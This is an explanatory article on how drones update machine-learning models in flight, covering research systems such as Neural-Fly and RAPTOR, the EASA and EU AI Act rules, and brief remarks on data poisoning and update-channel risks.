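# Online learning in drones: how they update their models in flight and how that can be attacked

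## What does it mean for a drone to learn in flight, and why would anyone want it?

Online learning in drones means updating a drone's machine-learning models while it is in use, with data that arrives during that use. A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. One of its models might find a person or a landing pad in the camera image, and another might predict how the aircraft will respond to its motors. Engineers normally train such models beforehand and don't change them after installation, so the models can't adapt to weather, loads, worn parts or unfamiliar scenery. Online learning lets them adapt, but it also means that anything the drone senses, including something an attacker has put in front of it, may change how it behaves from then on.

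### The computers on board

The flight controller is the computer that keeps the drone in the air. It runs autopilot software such as PX4 or ArduPilot, which are both open source and widely used. In the typical layouts that PX4 describes, the flight controller often has built-in motion sensors, a compass and a barometer. It also reads satellite positioning (GPS), distance sensors and optical-flow sensors, which estimate the drone's movement from how the ground appears to move beneath it. It uses all these readings to calculate commands for the motors. A telemetry radio connects the drone to a ground station, a computer people use to follow the flight and send instructions.

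Computer vision usually runs on a second machine, the companion computer. According to PX4's *Companion Computers*, this machine usually runs Linux and handles computationally heavy jobs such as collision prevention, while the flight controller runs the core flight and safety code. The two exchange messages in a shared format called MAVLink. In a simple example from ArduPilot's *Companion Computers*, the companion reads the autopilot's GPS position and triggers a photograph at chosen coordinates.

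*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues), a system for working out why a drone crashed, traced the chain of command in a simulated target-following flight from the camera through the target-following model to the attitude and position controllers, and then to the motors. The autopilot follows the model's commands, so if the model misinterprets an image, the drone can move wrongly even when all the flight code works as intended.

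### Parameters, loss and domain shift

A palm-sized drone that follows people illustrates what learning changes. In *Training on the Fly*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2024) used a neural network that takes a small greyscale image and returns four numbers: three for the person's position and one for the direction they are facing. The drone uses these numbers to stay a fixed distance in front of the person.

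Between image and answer stand about 304,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which output follows from which input. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In this case it adds up the differences between the four estimated numbers and the true ones. A gradient step then works out, for each parameter *w*, how the loss *L* would change if *w* grew slightly, and moves *w* the other way:

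*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Training repeats this step over many images. For this network, one full step takes 3.7 times as much arithmetic as running the network on an image without training, which matters on a drone that weighs under 50 grams.

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Cereda and colleagues flew two ready-made versions of the network in a room, and with a person, that were new to both. The version trained on 2,600 real images from elsewhere moved away from the person at once and completed 0% of the path. The version trained on 75,000 simulated images, with the same architecture, completed 91% on average over three flights.

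### Five things called adaptation

Sönmez, Rutherford and Valavanis (2024), in *A Survey of Offline- and Online-Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs*, divide the field into offline and online learning. In offline learning, the model stops updating once training ends. They define online learning more broadly than usual, as any case in which the model keeps learning during operation, whether or not it was trained beforehand. Drone engineers use "adaptation" for at least five procedures, some offline and some online.

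The simplest way to update a drone's model is to retrain it on the ground and install the new version. The controller in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) learned by trial and error in simulation, and its developers then added it to PX4 as a module. Such a model stays the same, whatever the drone senses in flight, until a person replaces it.

Cereda and colleagues moved a short period of training to the place where the drone is used. Their drone gathers 512 images on site and goes through them five times. Instead of human labels, it uses its own record of its movements and a few moments when the person stands at a known spot. The training takes 6.6 seconds on the GAP8 chip that the test drone carried, and about half a second on the newer GAP9. This fine-tuning happens once, after which the parameters are frozen again.

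Other systems keep updating as they fly. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-rotor drone that starts with a cautious controller and a simple physics model. During flight, a small neural network learns the difference between the physics model's prediction for the next instant and what the sensors then measure. The controller trains on the corrected model in simulated flights, which start from the drone's latest real state and are kept short to limit how much prediction errors accumulate. Another mechanism speeds up the requested path as far as safety constraints allow. In real flights, peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second within about 100 seconds of flying.

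Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, reduced the computation needed for continuous updates enough for an ordinary processor on the drone to run them. They freeze each pre-trained parameter matrix *W* and add a correction, *U*Σ*PV*ᵀ, where *U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and hold its dominant directions. Only *P*, a small square matrix, changes in flight. It starts at zero, so the drone begins with exactly the model it trained on the ground. On a real quadrotor, the method adjusted to a payload of 35% of the aircraft's weight.

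Adaptive control is an older idea with a narrower reach. The engineer writes an unknown force, such as wind, as a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *a*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙφₙ(*x*)

Only the weights *a* change in flight, following rules that engineers derive from stability theory. Altawaitan and Atanasov object that the fixed form limits what the controller can represent when the disturbance depends on the aircraft's motion in complicated ways. Neural-Fly, a system for flying in wind, falls in between. A neural network learns the functions before the flight, and only their coefficients change in flight. Sönmez and colleagues classify it as online learning.

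The remaining procedure, called in-context learning, changes no parameters in flight. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network of 2,084 parameters with a memory of 16 numbers, which it recalculates at every step from what it has sensed and commanded. They first trained 1,000 controllers, one for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, and then trained the small network to imitate all of them without giving it the aircraft's specifications. To do that well, the network has to infer what it is flying from how the aircraft responds, which it does within milliseconds. A linear formula applied to the 16 numbers recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio of simulated quadrotors with an R² of 0.949, where 1 would be perfect.

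Continuous updating is online learning, and so is fine-tuning at the site, although it ends before the mission begins. Adaptive control counts when the coefficients it adjusts belong to a learned model, as in Neural-Fly. With hand-picked functions, it is only closely related. Retraining on the ground does not count, and neither does RAPTOR, which can adjust quickly but is a static model (one whose parameters do not change after installation). The distinction affects how long misleading flight data can influence the drone. Eschmann and colleagues clear the RAPTOR network's memory each time they activate it, so the effect of a misleading minute of flight does not carry over to the next activation, whereas a changed parameter stays changed until something overwrites it.

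Where the computing happens matters less for the definition. In one simulated system in the survey by Sönmez and colleagues, a ground base station trains the drone's neural network during the flight. The station can send the drone either its next command or the whole network. Sending the network takes longer, but it lets the drone keep flying if the connection drops.

The survey also suggests this field was small. Sönmez and colleagues reviewed 55 offline papers published since 2015 and only 11 online ones. They labeled eight of the 11 as simulation and three as experiments, but the labels are rough, because the survey describes tests on a commercial DJI quadrotor for one of the eight. Their count ends in early 2024, before the real flights by Ren and colleagues and by Altawaitan and Atanasov.

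### Reasons to update on board

Nobody can train a model in advance for everything a drone will meet. Ren and colleagues point to worn hardware, draining batteries and aerodynamic effects, which make a real drone behave differently from the simulated one. A fixed controller has to leave a safety margin for all of them at once, so it flies the drone slowly. In their inspection test under strong wind, two minutes of real-world training cut the time to complete the mission by 42%. Models that use camera images have the same problem. In *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, an early survey that covers drones and self-driving cars, Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021) note that new backgrounds and lighting can shift a model's inputs while its task stays the same.

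Learning in flight also lets a drone adapt to sudden changes. A drone becomes heavier as soon as it picks up a parcel, and recording data, retraining the model on the ground and reinstalling it takes too long to help during that flight. Shaheen and colleagues stress that small devices lack the resources for full retraining on board, so researchers are interested in updating only a small part of the model. When Cereda and colleagues updated just the last layer of their network, the arithmetic per image and step fell from 53.1 million operations to about 20,000. In three real flights of each version, the network they tuned this way without human labels strayed an average of 0.78 metres from its proper position, 26% less than the 1.05 metres for the simulation-trained network without tuning.

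Limited radio bandwidth is another reason to learn on board. Huang and colleagues assume that a drone can send between 0.25 and 5 megabits per second to the ground. Cereda and colleagues' drone captures small greyscale images, 160 by 96 pixels at 48 frames per second, but uncompressed they still come to about 5.9 megabits per second. Sending only the 512 training images would take about four minutes at the slowest rate and 13 seconds at the fastest. Compression would shorten this considerably, and for a model this small, sending the images down and the updated model back looks feasible on a good link. The case for learning on board is stronger for drones that capture larger images or lose contact altogether.

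### The case for a static model

Better training on the ground can provide much of the benefit of online learning. In Cereda and colleagues' flights, which were meant to show the benefit of tuning, most of the improvement came before the drone learned anything on site. Replacing 2,600 real training images with 75,000 simulated ones raised path completion from 0% to 91%. Fine-tuning without human labels then brought it to between 92% and 100%, depending on which parameters they updated. The two approaches also work together, since the networks with the larger and more varied training set improved more when tuned.

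For flight control, RAPTOR is the strongest evidence on this side. Eschmann and colleagues flew the same network on ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It hovered with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles, half the take-off weight, and flew outdoors in wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts to 10. It also flew an aircraft with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, which was not part of its training. On a small Crazyflie drone, its average tracking error on a figure-eight was 0.19 metres, against 0.17 for a controller trained specifically for that aircraft. Training takes about 36 hours on one laptop and is done once. PX4's *RAPTOR* module, which the project still marks as experimental, reads the network's parameters from a memory card, so an engineer can upload a retrained network without reinstalling the autopilot.

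Training on many different aircraft would probably not have been enough without memory. Eschmann and colleagues argue that a controller without memory must choose actions that are safe for the weakest aircraft it trained on, even when it is flying a strong one. Memory lets the controller tell them apart, but it works best on differences that resemble those in training. Training covered thrust-to-weight ratios only up to 5, and in a simulator with a ratio of 12, the network kept control of the quadrotor but made large errors in height. Eschmann and colleagues propose widening the training range, which works for any condition that someone thinks of in advance. They also did not try to make RAPTOR get faster with practice on its own aircraft, as Ren and colleagues' controller does.

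Learning in flight has drawbacks that a static model avoids. Ren and colleagues point out that a small error near the limits of stability can cause a crash, and that short battery life leaves little data to learn from. A network may also lose old skills as it learns new ones. Huang and colleagues call the version that people trained and tested before departure the "ground station model". Once the drone starts updating, that version no longer matches the one in the air, so engineers don't know exactly what they are flying.

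Sönmez and colleagues cite stability proofs for only four of the 11 online methods, and they observe that the neural networks always work alongside a conventional controller or optimiser. One simulated design in their survey runs a static copy of the controller beside the learning one and switches to the static copy whenever the drone nears its safety limits.

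## Do drones in service learn in flight, and what do the rules allow?

Researchers have flown drones that learn in the air, but there is little public evidence that drones in service do the same. Huang and colleagues, who built the crash-investigation system FIRA, write that modern UAVs increasingly learn online. They cite product pages from Skydio, an American maker of self-flying camera drones, and Wing, the delivery-drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A product page that shows a drone flying itself is evidence of online learning only if the maker also states that the model's parameters change during use.

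A static model is enough for most of what such drones do. Engineers can train a network on the ground to recognise branches or a delivery spot, install it, and improve it with software updates between flights. Customers would find it hard to tell such a drone from one that learns in flight, because both get better over the months. One check would be to compare the parameter file before and after a flight, with no software update in between. If the two versions are identical, the drone kept nothing it may have learned. Without such evidence, Huang and colleagues' claim is plausible as a forecast but does not establish that any particular drone on sale learns in flight.

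### Training on the ground with battlefield data

Public reporting on military drones mostly describes training on the ground. A well-documented example is Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform where developers train drone models on data from the war. It opened to British companies in September 2026. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but this was the first time it had given a foreign country access to its training infrastructure, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

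The platform holds more than 5 million video frames labelled with what they show, and sensor data on millions of detected objects such as tanks, artillery and other drones. Most of the data come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Companies work inside a secure environment and cannot download the underlying dataset. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects.

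The ministry is especially interested in drones that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Loss of contact is also one of the main arguments for learning on board, but in this case developers train the model on battlefield scenes before the flight instead. A static model can recognise a tank without a radio link, and developers need to replace it only when the tanks or their hiding places no longer look like those in the training data.

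Labelling limits how much footage developers can use this way. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war. If annotators labelled one frame per second, 5 million labelled frames would cover about 1,400 hours, or 0.3% of that video. The Ukrainian platform and the American project use separate collections, but the comparison helps explain the interest in models that learn without human labels.

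Russia has announced a similar arrangement. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) describes a defence ministry platform that gives drone developers access to combat data, and reports that more than 40 organisations take part. Sputnik is Russian state media, so its report is weak evidence of how well the platform works.

Attackers can still interfere with training on the ground, because each side in a war partly controls what the other side's cameras see. Images of decoys or disguised vehicles can end up in the training data. But developers have time to look for such images and test the new model before it flies, which isn't possible when a drone updates itself every few seconds. Ukraine delays its data to protect soldiers, and the delay could also be used for these checks.

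Developers can then send the new model to the drones by radio, which is called an over-the-air update. At the link speeds that Huang and colleagues assume, and with one byte per parameter, the person-following network of Cereda and colleagues would take between half a second and ten seconds to send. A model with 10 million parameters would take between 16 seconds and a little over five minutes. A ground team could therefore replace the models of a whole swarm during a mission if the link held. The drones would then behave differently without having learned anything themselves. Each would receive the same parameters, which the team could test first. Someone standing in front of the camera could not change the model, but an attacker who broke into the update channel could change the model on every drone at once.

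Federated learning comes closer to online learning. Each drone trains its own copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a server. The server combines them into a weighted average:

*w* ← (*n*₁/*N*)·*w*₁ + … + (*n*ₖ/*N*)·*w*ₖ

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the parameters from *k* drones, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the numbers of examples each drone trained on, and *N* is the total. The server sends the average back, and the next round begins. The drones don't have to transmit their footage, which saves bandwidth if the model is smaller than the video. However, averaging also spreads one drone's mistakes to the others. If ten drones contribute equally and one has learned something false, all ten receive its error at a tenth of the original size.

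It is unclear whether drones already learn in flight during combat. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries increasingly consider real-time battlefield learning as they try to counter new threats. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that any drone in service trains itself.

### EASA's guidance covers frozen models

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning for safety-related systems on aircraft and on the ground. The guidance covers only offline learning, "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval", and explicitly excludes online learning. A manufacturer seeking approval for a drone model that keeps changing after approval would therefore have no agreed list of the evidence to supply, although the guidance does not ban such models.

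The concept paper is not law, and EASA describes its objectives as a first set rather than definitive guidance. But EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for products with features that the existing rules don't cover.

Frozen models face limits too. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level according to how much harm its failure could do, from A for catastrophic failures down to D for minor ones. EASA will at first accept no components at levels A or B that use supervised learning, which relies on labelled data. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA says some methods for demonstrating safety are less mature for unsupervised learning, such as generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on data it has not seen before. A drone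 that trains itself without human labels would probably face this stricter limit even if it stopped learning before approval. However, EASA acknowledges that some methods mix the two kinds of learning.

Issue 02 also omits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This excludes the neural controller that developers added to PX4, even though that controller's parameters never change after installation. Issue 02 also stops at Level 2 of EASA's AI levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, while Level 2 AI can act by itself under the full oversight of a person who can override it. Level 3 AI has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or takes no part. Issue 02 could therefore cover a drone whose remote pilot can always step in, but not one that carries out its mission alone.

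The uses closest to approval don't depend on learning in flight. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois writes that the first certified systems might warn pilots of runway overruns, followed by systems that detect other traffic. For drones, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad and avoiding other aircraft. A vision model could do either task without updating in flight.

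EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. The first rules will therefore probably assume a frozen model as well, though neither EASA's summary nor the terms of reference mentions online learning.

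In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, Level 3, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge instead of learning from examples. None of these additions is online learning. Engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval, and a frozen model can have full authority over an aircraft. Issue 03 could therefore cover PX4's neural controller and drones that fly without supervision without covering models that change in flight. The announcement does not address whether it covers such models.

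None of this was final by September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the NPA had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

### Which drones need approval at all?

Many small drones never go through the kind of approval that EASA's concept paper supports. European rules divide civil drone flights into three categories. The open category covers low-risk flights with drones under 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight, and these need no authorisation in advance. In the specific category, a national authority usually authorises the operation after a risk assessment. Only the certified category, for the riskiest flights, resembles the system for crewed aircraft. In July 2025, EASA published draft airworthiness guidance for drones that don't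 have to be certified, according to Agence Europe's *EASA consults on guidance for drone airworthiness* (2025).

The AI rules may later apply to these drones. EASA intends to amend the EU regulations on drones as products, drone operations and drone airworthiness, according to its terms of reference, which also list drone manufacturers among the affected groups. EU aviation safety law excludes aircraft, including drones, on military, police, border-control and similar state duties, although member states can choose to apply parts of it to some of them.

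In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which finishes training before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA treats them as different safety problems and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap is a plan, so it does not permit or forbid drones that learn in flight.

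Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a rule that covers aircraft under 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms) and does not require an airworthiness certificate. The pilot is responsible for making sure the drone is safe to fly. The FAA would therefore not normally have approved the drone's original model, let alone a version updated in flight. This makes the lack of an approval route for online learning a much smaller obstacle for these drones than for large cargo drones.

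### The EU AI Act and its limits

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, directly addresses continued learning. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. If such a system keeps learning after sale, its developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

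*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such a feedback loop can cause domain shift, because a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. For example, when a drone follows a person, its estimate of the person's position determines where it flies and what its camera records next, so a wrong estimate can lead it to collect misleading images. If the drone also trains on those images, the error can become part of the model.

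The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. According to the text on AI Act Explorer, one purpose is to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to "learn" in use.

For most civil drones, however, Article 15 does not apply directly. The Act lists the aviation law on unmanned aircraft in Section B of its Annex I, which covers product laws that keep their own approval procedures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, including the definition of high-risk systems and a new provision on testing in real-world conditions. Aviation law is to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The amendment also postponed the Act's own rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products to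 2 August 2028.

The new testing provision might help developers of learning drones. It lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products, provided they first notify the European Commission of the framework for the tests. The tests must still comply with aviation law. Laboratory research faces fewer restrictions because the Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

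The EU's AI Act excludes AI for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. The Act, which names data poisoning, therefore does not cover military drones, the drones most exposed to deliberate deception. Armed forces can set their own requirements, but neither Article 15 of the Act nor EASA's guidance obliges them to.

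In one respect, the Act is more open to online learning than EASA's Issue 02. Under Article 43, a company can describe in advance how its system will change as it learns. If that description was part of the original assessment, the changes it covers do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment. But aviation law is due to take over the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, not Article 43, so drone makers can't assume they will get the same option.

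### Approving a model that will change

Approval is normally based on evidence about one version of a product. For machine learning, EASA asks for "learning assurance", planned work to show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The finished model must also perform as required, including on data it has not seen. If a drone keeps learning in flight, part of the learning process happens after engineers have submitted their evidence.

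The process for moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft is also designed for models that have finished learning. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) follows this process under EASA's guidance and a draft industry standard called ED-324. Engineers train and verify the model offline, write an exact description of it, and use that description to build the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The airborne version must preserve the trained model's semantics, meaning it must carry out the model's mathematical operations accurately. The description contains no learning rate or loss function, because a finished model does not need them. A drone that learns in flight needs both, along with software that calculates updates and determines when to make them, and all of this would need approval too.

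A larger difficulty is that the later versions of the model depend on data that nobody has yet collected. If a drone starts with parameters *w*₀ and takes *k* gradient steps, it ends with

*w*ₖ = *w*₀ − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)

where η is the learning rate and each *g* is the gradient that the drone calculates from the data at that step. Engineers can test *w*₀ before the flight. They cannot test *w*ₖ, because it depends on what the drone meets. Two drones that leave the factory with identical models will have different ones after flying different routes. An attacker who controls some of what a drone senses can influence some of the terms in the sum, and so the model that comes out of it.

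Aviation authorities also need to know which version of a model a drone is running. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) counts configuration control, the tracking of versions and changes, as part of AI assurance. It warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and suggests that authorities ask how operators will detect data drift, a gradual form of domain shift. A manufacturer that retrains on the ground can detect drift, train a new version, test it and record which drones receive it. A drone that updates its model once per second would produce 1,200 versions to track in a 20-minute flight.

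Regulators could approve the update rule instead of each version of the model. Engineers would have to show that the aircraft stays safe whatever data it receives, for example because the rule can change only a few parameters within fixed limits. Adaptive control offers an example, since its update rules often come with stability proofs. Such proofs are less common for learning methods, as the survey by Sönmez and colleagues showed.

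Learning that stops before the mission is easier to fit into the existing system. Cereda and colleagues' drone freezes its parameters again before it sets off. An operator could then test the new version on fresh images from the same place and keep the old one if the new one did worse. But the test would have to be brief, and the drone could check few of its answers because it has the person's true position only at certain moments.

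## How does a flight controller learn the wind?

A flight controller can learn the effect of wind from the drone's own motion, without human labels. The controller has a simple physical model that predicts the drone's acceleration from its mass, gravity and the thrust its motors should produce. Sensors then measure the actual acceleration. The difference between the two comes from whatever the model leaves out, such as wind, a parcel or a chipped propeller, plus any measurement error.

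Engineers call this gap the residual, and they can express it as a force:

*y* = *m* × (measured acceleration − predicted acceleration)

If a 2.6-kilogram drone accelerates sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared when the model predicts no sideways acceleration, an unexplained force of 1.3 newtons is acting on it. The controller can tilt the drone to push back with the same force. But the force of the wind depends on how the drone is moving and leaning, so it changes whenever the drone turns. A controller that only reacts to the latest measurement is always slightly late, while one that has learned how the force varies with the drone's motion and tilt can anticipate the change.

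### What Neural-Fly learns before take-off

*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) describes Neural-Fly, a system from the California Institute of Technology, as the most prominent example of a learned wind model accurate enough for control. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, started from the idea that the same few patterns of force appear in every wind, and that only their mixture changes. They write the unknown force as

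*f* ≈ φ(*x*)*a*

Here *x* is a list of 11 numbers that give the drone's velocity, its orientation and the commands to its four motors. A neural network, φ, turns them into four outputs, called basis functions. The force along each of the three axes is a weighted sum of these four outputs. Each axis has its own four coefficients *a*, which makes 12 in all. The network's roughly 6,900 parameters stay fixed in flight.

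To train the network, O'Connell and colleagues flew a drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 22 km/h, and collected 36,000 samples. They calculated the drone's acceleration from its recorded motion and subtracted the physical model's prediction. Each round of training found the coefficients that best fit one batch of data from a given wind, then adjusted the network so that the same coefficients also fit another batch from that wind. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

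The training also has to stop the network from memorising the forces that go with each training wind. A drone leans further into a stronger wind, so the network could identify the wind from the drone's angle, and the coefficients would no longer be needed to account for it. The network would then give wrong forces whenever the drone leaned that way for some other reason. To prevent this, a second network learns to predict the wind from the main network's four outputs, and the training penalises the main network when the prediction is correct.

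### The update rule in flight

In flight, the controller subtracts its estimate of the wind force, φ*â*, from the force it commands. The hat on *â* marks it as an estimate. The coefficients change according to this rule:

d*â*/d*t* = −λ*â* − *P*φᵀ*R*⁻¹(φ*â* − *y*) + *P*φᵀ*s*

The decay term, −λ*â*, pulls the coefficients slowly towards zero, which stops them from drifting when the flight data contain little information about them. O'Connell and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so decay alone would halve a coefficient in about 70 seconds.

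The prediction-error term adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference between the force the model predicts, φ*â*, and the measured force, *y*. *R* reflects how noisy the engineers expect the measurement to be, and a larger *R* makes the correction smaller.

The tracking-error term uses *s*, which combines the drone's velocity and position errors. If the drone keeps drifting downwind of its path, the wind estimate is too low, and this term raises the estimate.

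The matrix *P* sets the size of the steps, and it changes in flight too:

d*P*/d*t* = −2λ*P* + *Q* − *P*φᵀ*R*⁻¹φ*P*

*Q* represents how quickly the wind may change. It makes *P* grow, while informative data make *P* shrink. If recent flight data contained little information about a coefficient, the controller therefore adjusts that coefficient in larger steps when informative data arrive.

Without the tracking-error term, these equations amount to a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. O'Connell and colleagues warn that simply attaching such an estimator to a controller can make a drone unstable. The estimate changes how the drone moves, and that motion produces the data for the next estimate. The tracking-error term is meant to keep this loop stable.

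### What the stability proof guarantees

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

*C*₁‖*d*‖ + *C*₂‖ε‖ + *C*₃(λ‖*a*‖ + ‖d*a*/d*t*‖)

where each quantity takes its largest value over time. The part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce is *d*, and ε is the error in the measured force. The last bracket covers the decay and the speed at which the wind changes. The constants depend on the network and the controller's settings, so the proof does not promise any particular number of centimetres.

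The proof tracks a single number, *V*, which plays the role of energy:

*V* = *s*ᵀ*Ms* + *ã*ᵀ*P*⁻¹*ã*

*M* is the drone's mass matrix and *ã* is the error in the coefficients. *V* is zero only when the drone is on its path and the coefficients are right. Wrong coefficients push the drone off course, but in the equation for the change in *V*, the tracking-error term cancels this effect exactly. What remains is

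d*V*/d*t* ≤ −2α*V* + 2*cD*√*V*

where α and *c* are positive constants and *D* measures the combined disturbances. Whenever √*V* is larger than *cD*/α, the right-hand side is negative and *V* must fall. Older adaptive controllers often needed the drone to keep manoeuvring so that every coefficient showed its effect. The decay term removes that requirement.

The guarantee assumes that the planned path is smooth, that the measurement error has a limit, and that the drone produces the force the controller commands. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can push sideways, which takes time, and its motors have a maximum thrust. O'Connell and colleagues say the behaviour near that maximum needs more research.

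The equations also describe continuous change, while the real controller updates in steps, 50 times per second. A simple stepped version of the equations sometimes gave *P* values that the proof rules out, so O'Connell and colleagues replaced it with a more careful calculation. Anyone approving such a controller would need to check the software as well as the proof.

### Flights in the wind tunnel

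The test drone weighed 2.6 kilograms and ran Neural-Fly on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, alongside the standard PX4 autopilot. It flew a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. The strongest test wind, 43.6 km/h, was about twice the strongest in training.

O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with three other controllers. The nonlinear controller corrects for wind by slowly adding up past errors. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control both estimate the missing force directly from recent measurements. They also tested two variants of Neural-Fly, one with a network trained on a different drone and one with no network. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres over six laps.

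| Controller | No wind | 15.1 km/h | 30.6 km/h | 43.6 km/h | Varying, 22.0–39.2 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, no network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's network | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

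Neural-Fly's error was on average 35% lower than INDI's and 42% lower than L1 adaptive control's. Compared with INDI, its error was 33% lower in varying wind but only 14% lower in the strongest steady wind, where the network was furthest from its training data.

The version without a network uses the same update rule, so comparing the two shows what training beforehand contributes. In varying wind, the error was 12.1 centimetres without the network and 6.9 with it. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the difference to delay. Controllers without a learned model follow the measured force slightly late, and making them react faster also amplifies noise. Once Neural-Fly's coefficients suit the current wind, the network can predict how the force will change as the drone turns, and the coefficients need little further adjustment.

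None of these flights froze Neural-Fly's coefficients, however, so they do not show separately how much the learning in flight contributed.

### Retraining the policy as well

Neural-Fly updates only the controller's estimate of the wind. Ren and colleagues' drone also retrains its policy, the network that turns the drone's state into commands. The drone's speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flying. Its residual model learns corrections to both acceleration and rotation. Because measured accelerations are noisy, Ren and colleagues instead train the model to predict the drone's whole next state, meaning its position, velocity and orientation one step ahead. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the next sensor readings.

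Each update takes about nine seconds, three for the residual model and six for the policy. A workstation with a powerful graphics card runs the updates and sends commands to the drone 50 times per second. The drone speeds up only while the predicted tracking error stays within a set limit, so a more accurate model lets it fly faster.

Ren and colleagues also changed the aircraft itself. They added 60 grams to the 192-gram drone, clipped its propeller tips, and then did both at once. In each case the tracking error fell sharply after one update, and the drone then found a new top speed, lower than the unmodified drone's.

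A simulation with a wind of 5 metres per second allowed a more controlled comparison. After one update, the learning drone's tracking error was about a quarter of that of a version without the residual model. After ten updates, the learning drone had sped up from 2.6 to 6.8 metres per second and still kept its error below 0.35 metres. The other version could also adjust its speed, but it got no faster than 4.7 metres per second. This supports the claim that the residual model makes the extra speed possible, though a uniform wind is easier to learn than gusts around a building.

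An earlier system from the same Zurich laboratory shows that such learning can help when a drone meets a stronger disturbance than a fixed policy was trained on. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a residual model on the last two to five seconds of flight and updated the policy every five seconds. They compared it in simulation with DATT, a controller that estimates disturbances in flight but keeps its policy network fixed. Under a push stronger than any in DATT's training, the learning drone hovered with an average error of 0.105 metres, against 0.231 for DATT. DATT crashed when it had to follow a circle or a figure-eight under the same push.

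Under a weaker push that fell within its training range, DATT followed the circle much more accurately, with an error of 0.040 metres compared with 0.135 metres. A fixed policy was better for that task as long as the engineers had anticipated the conditions.
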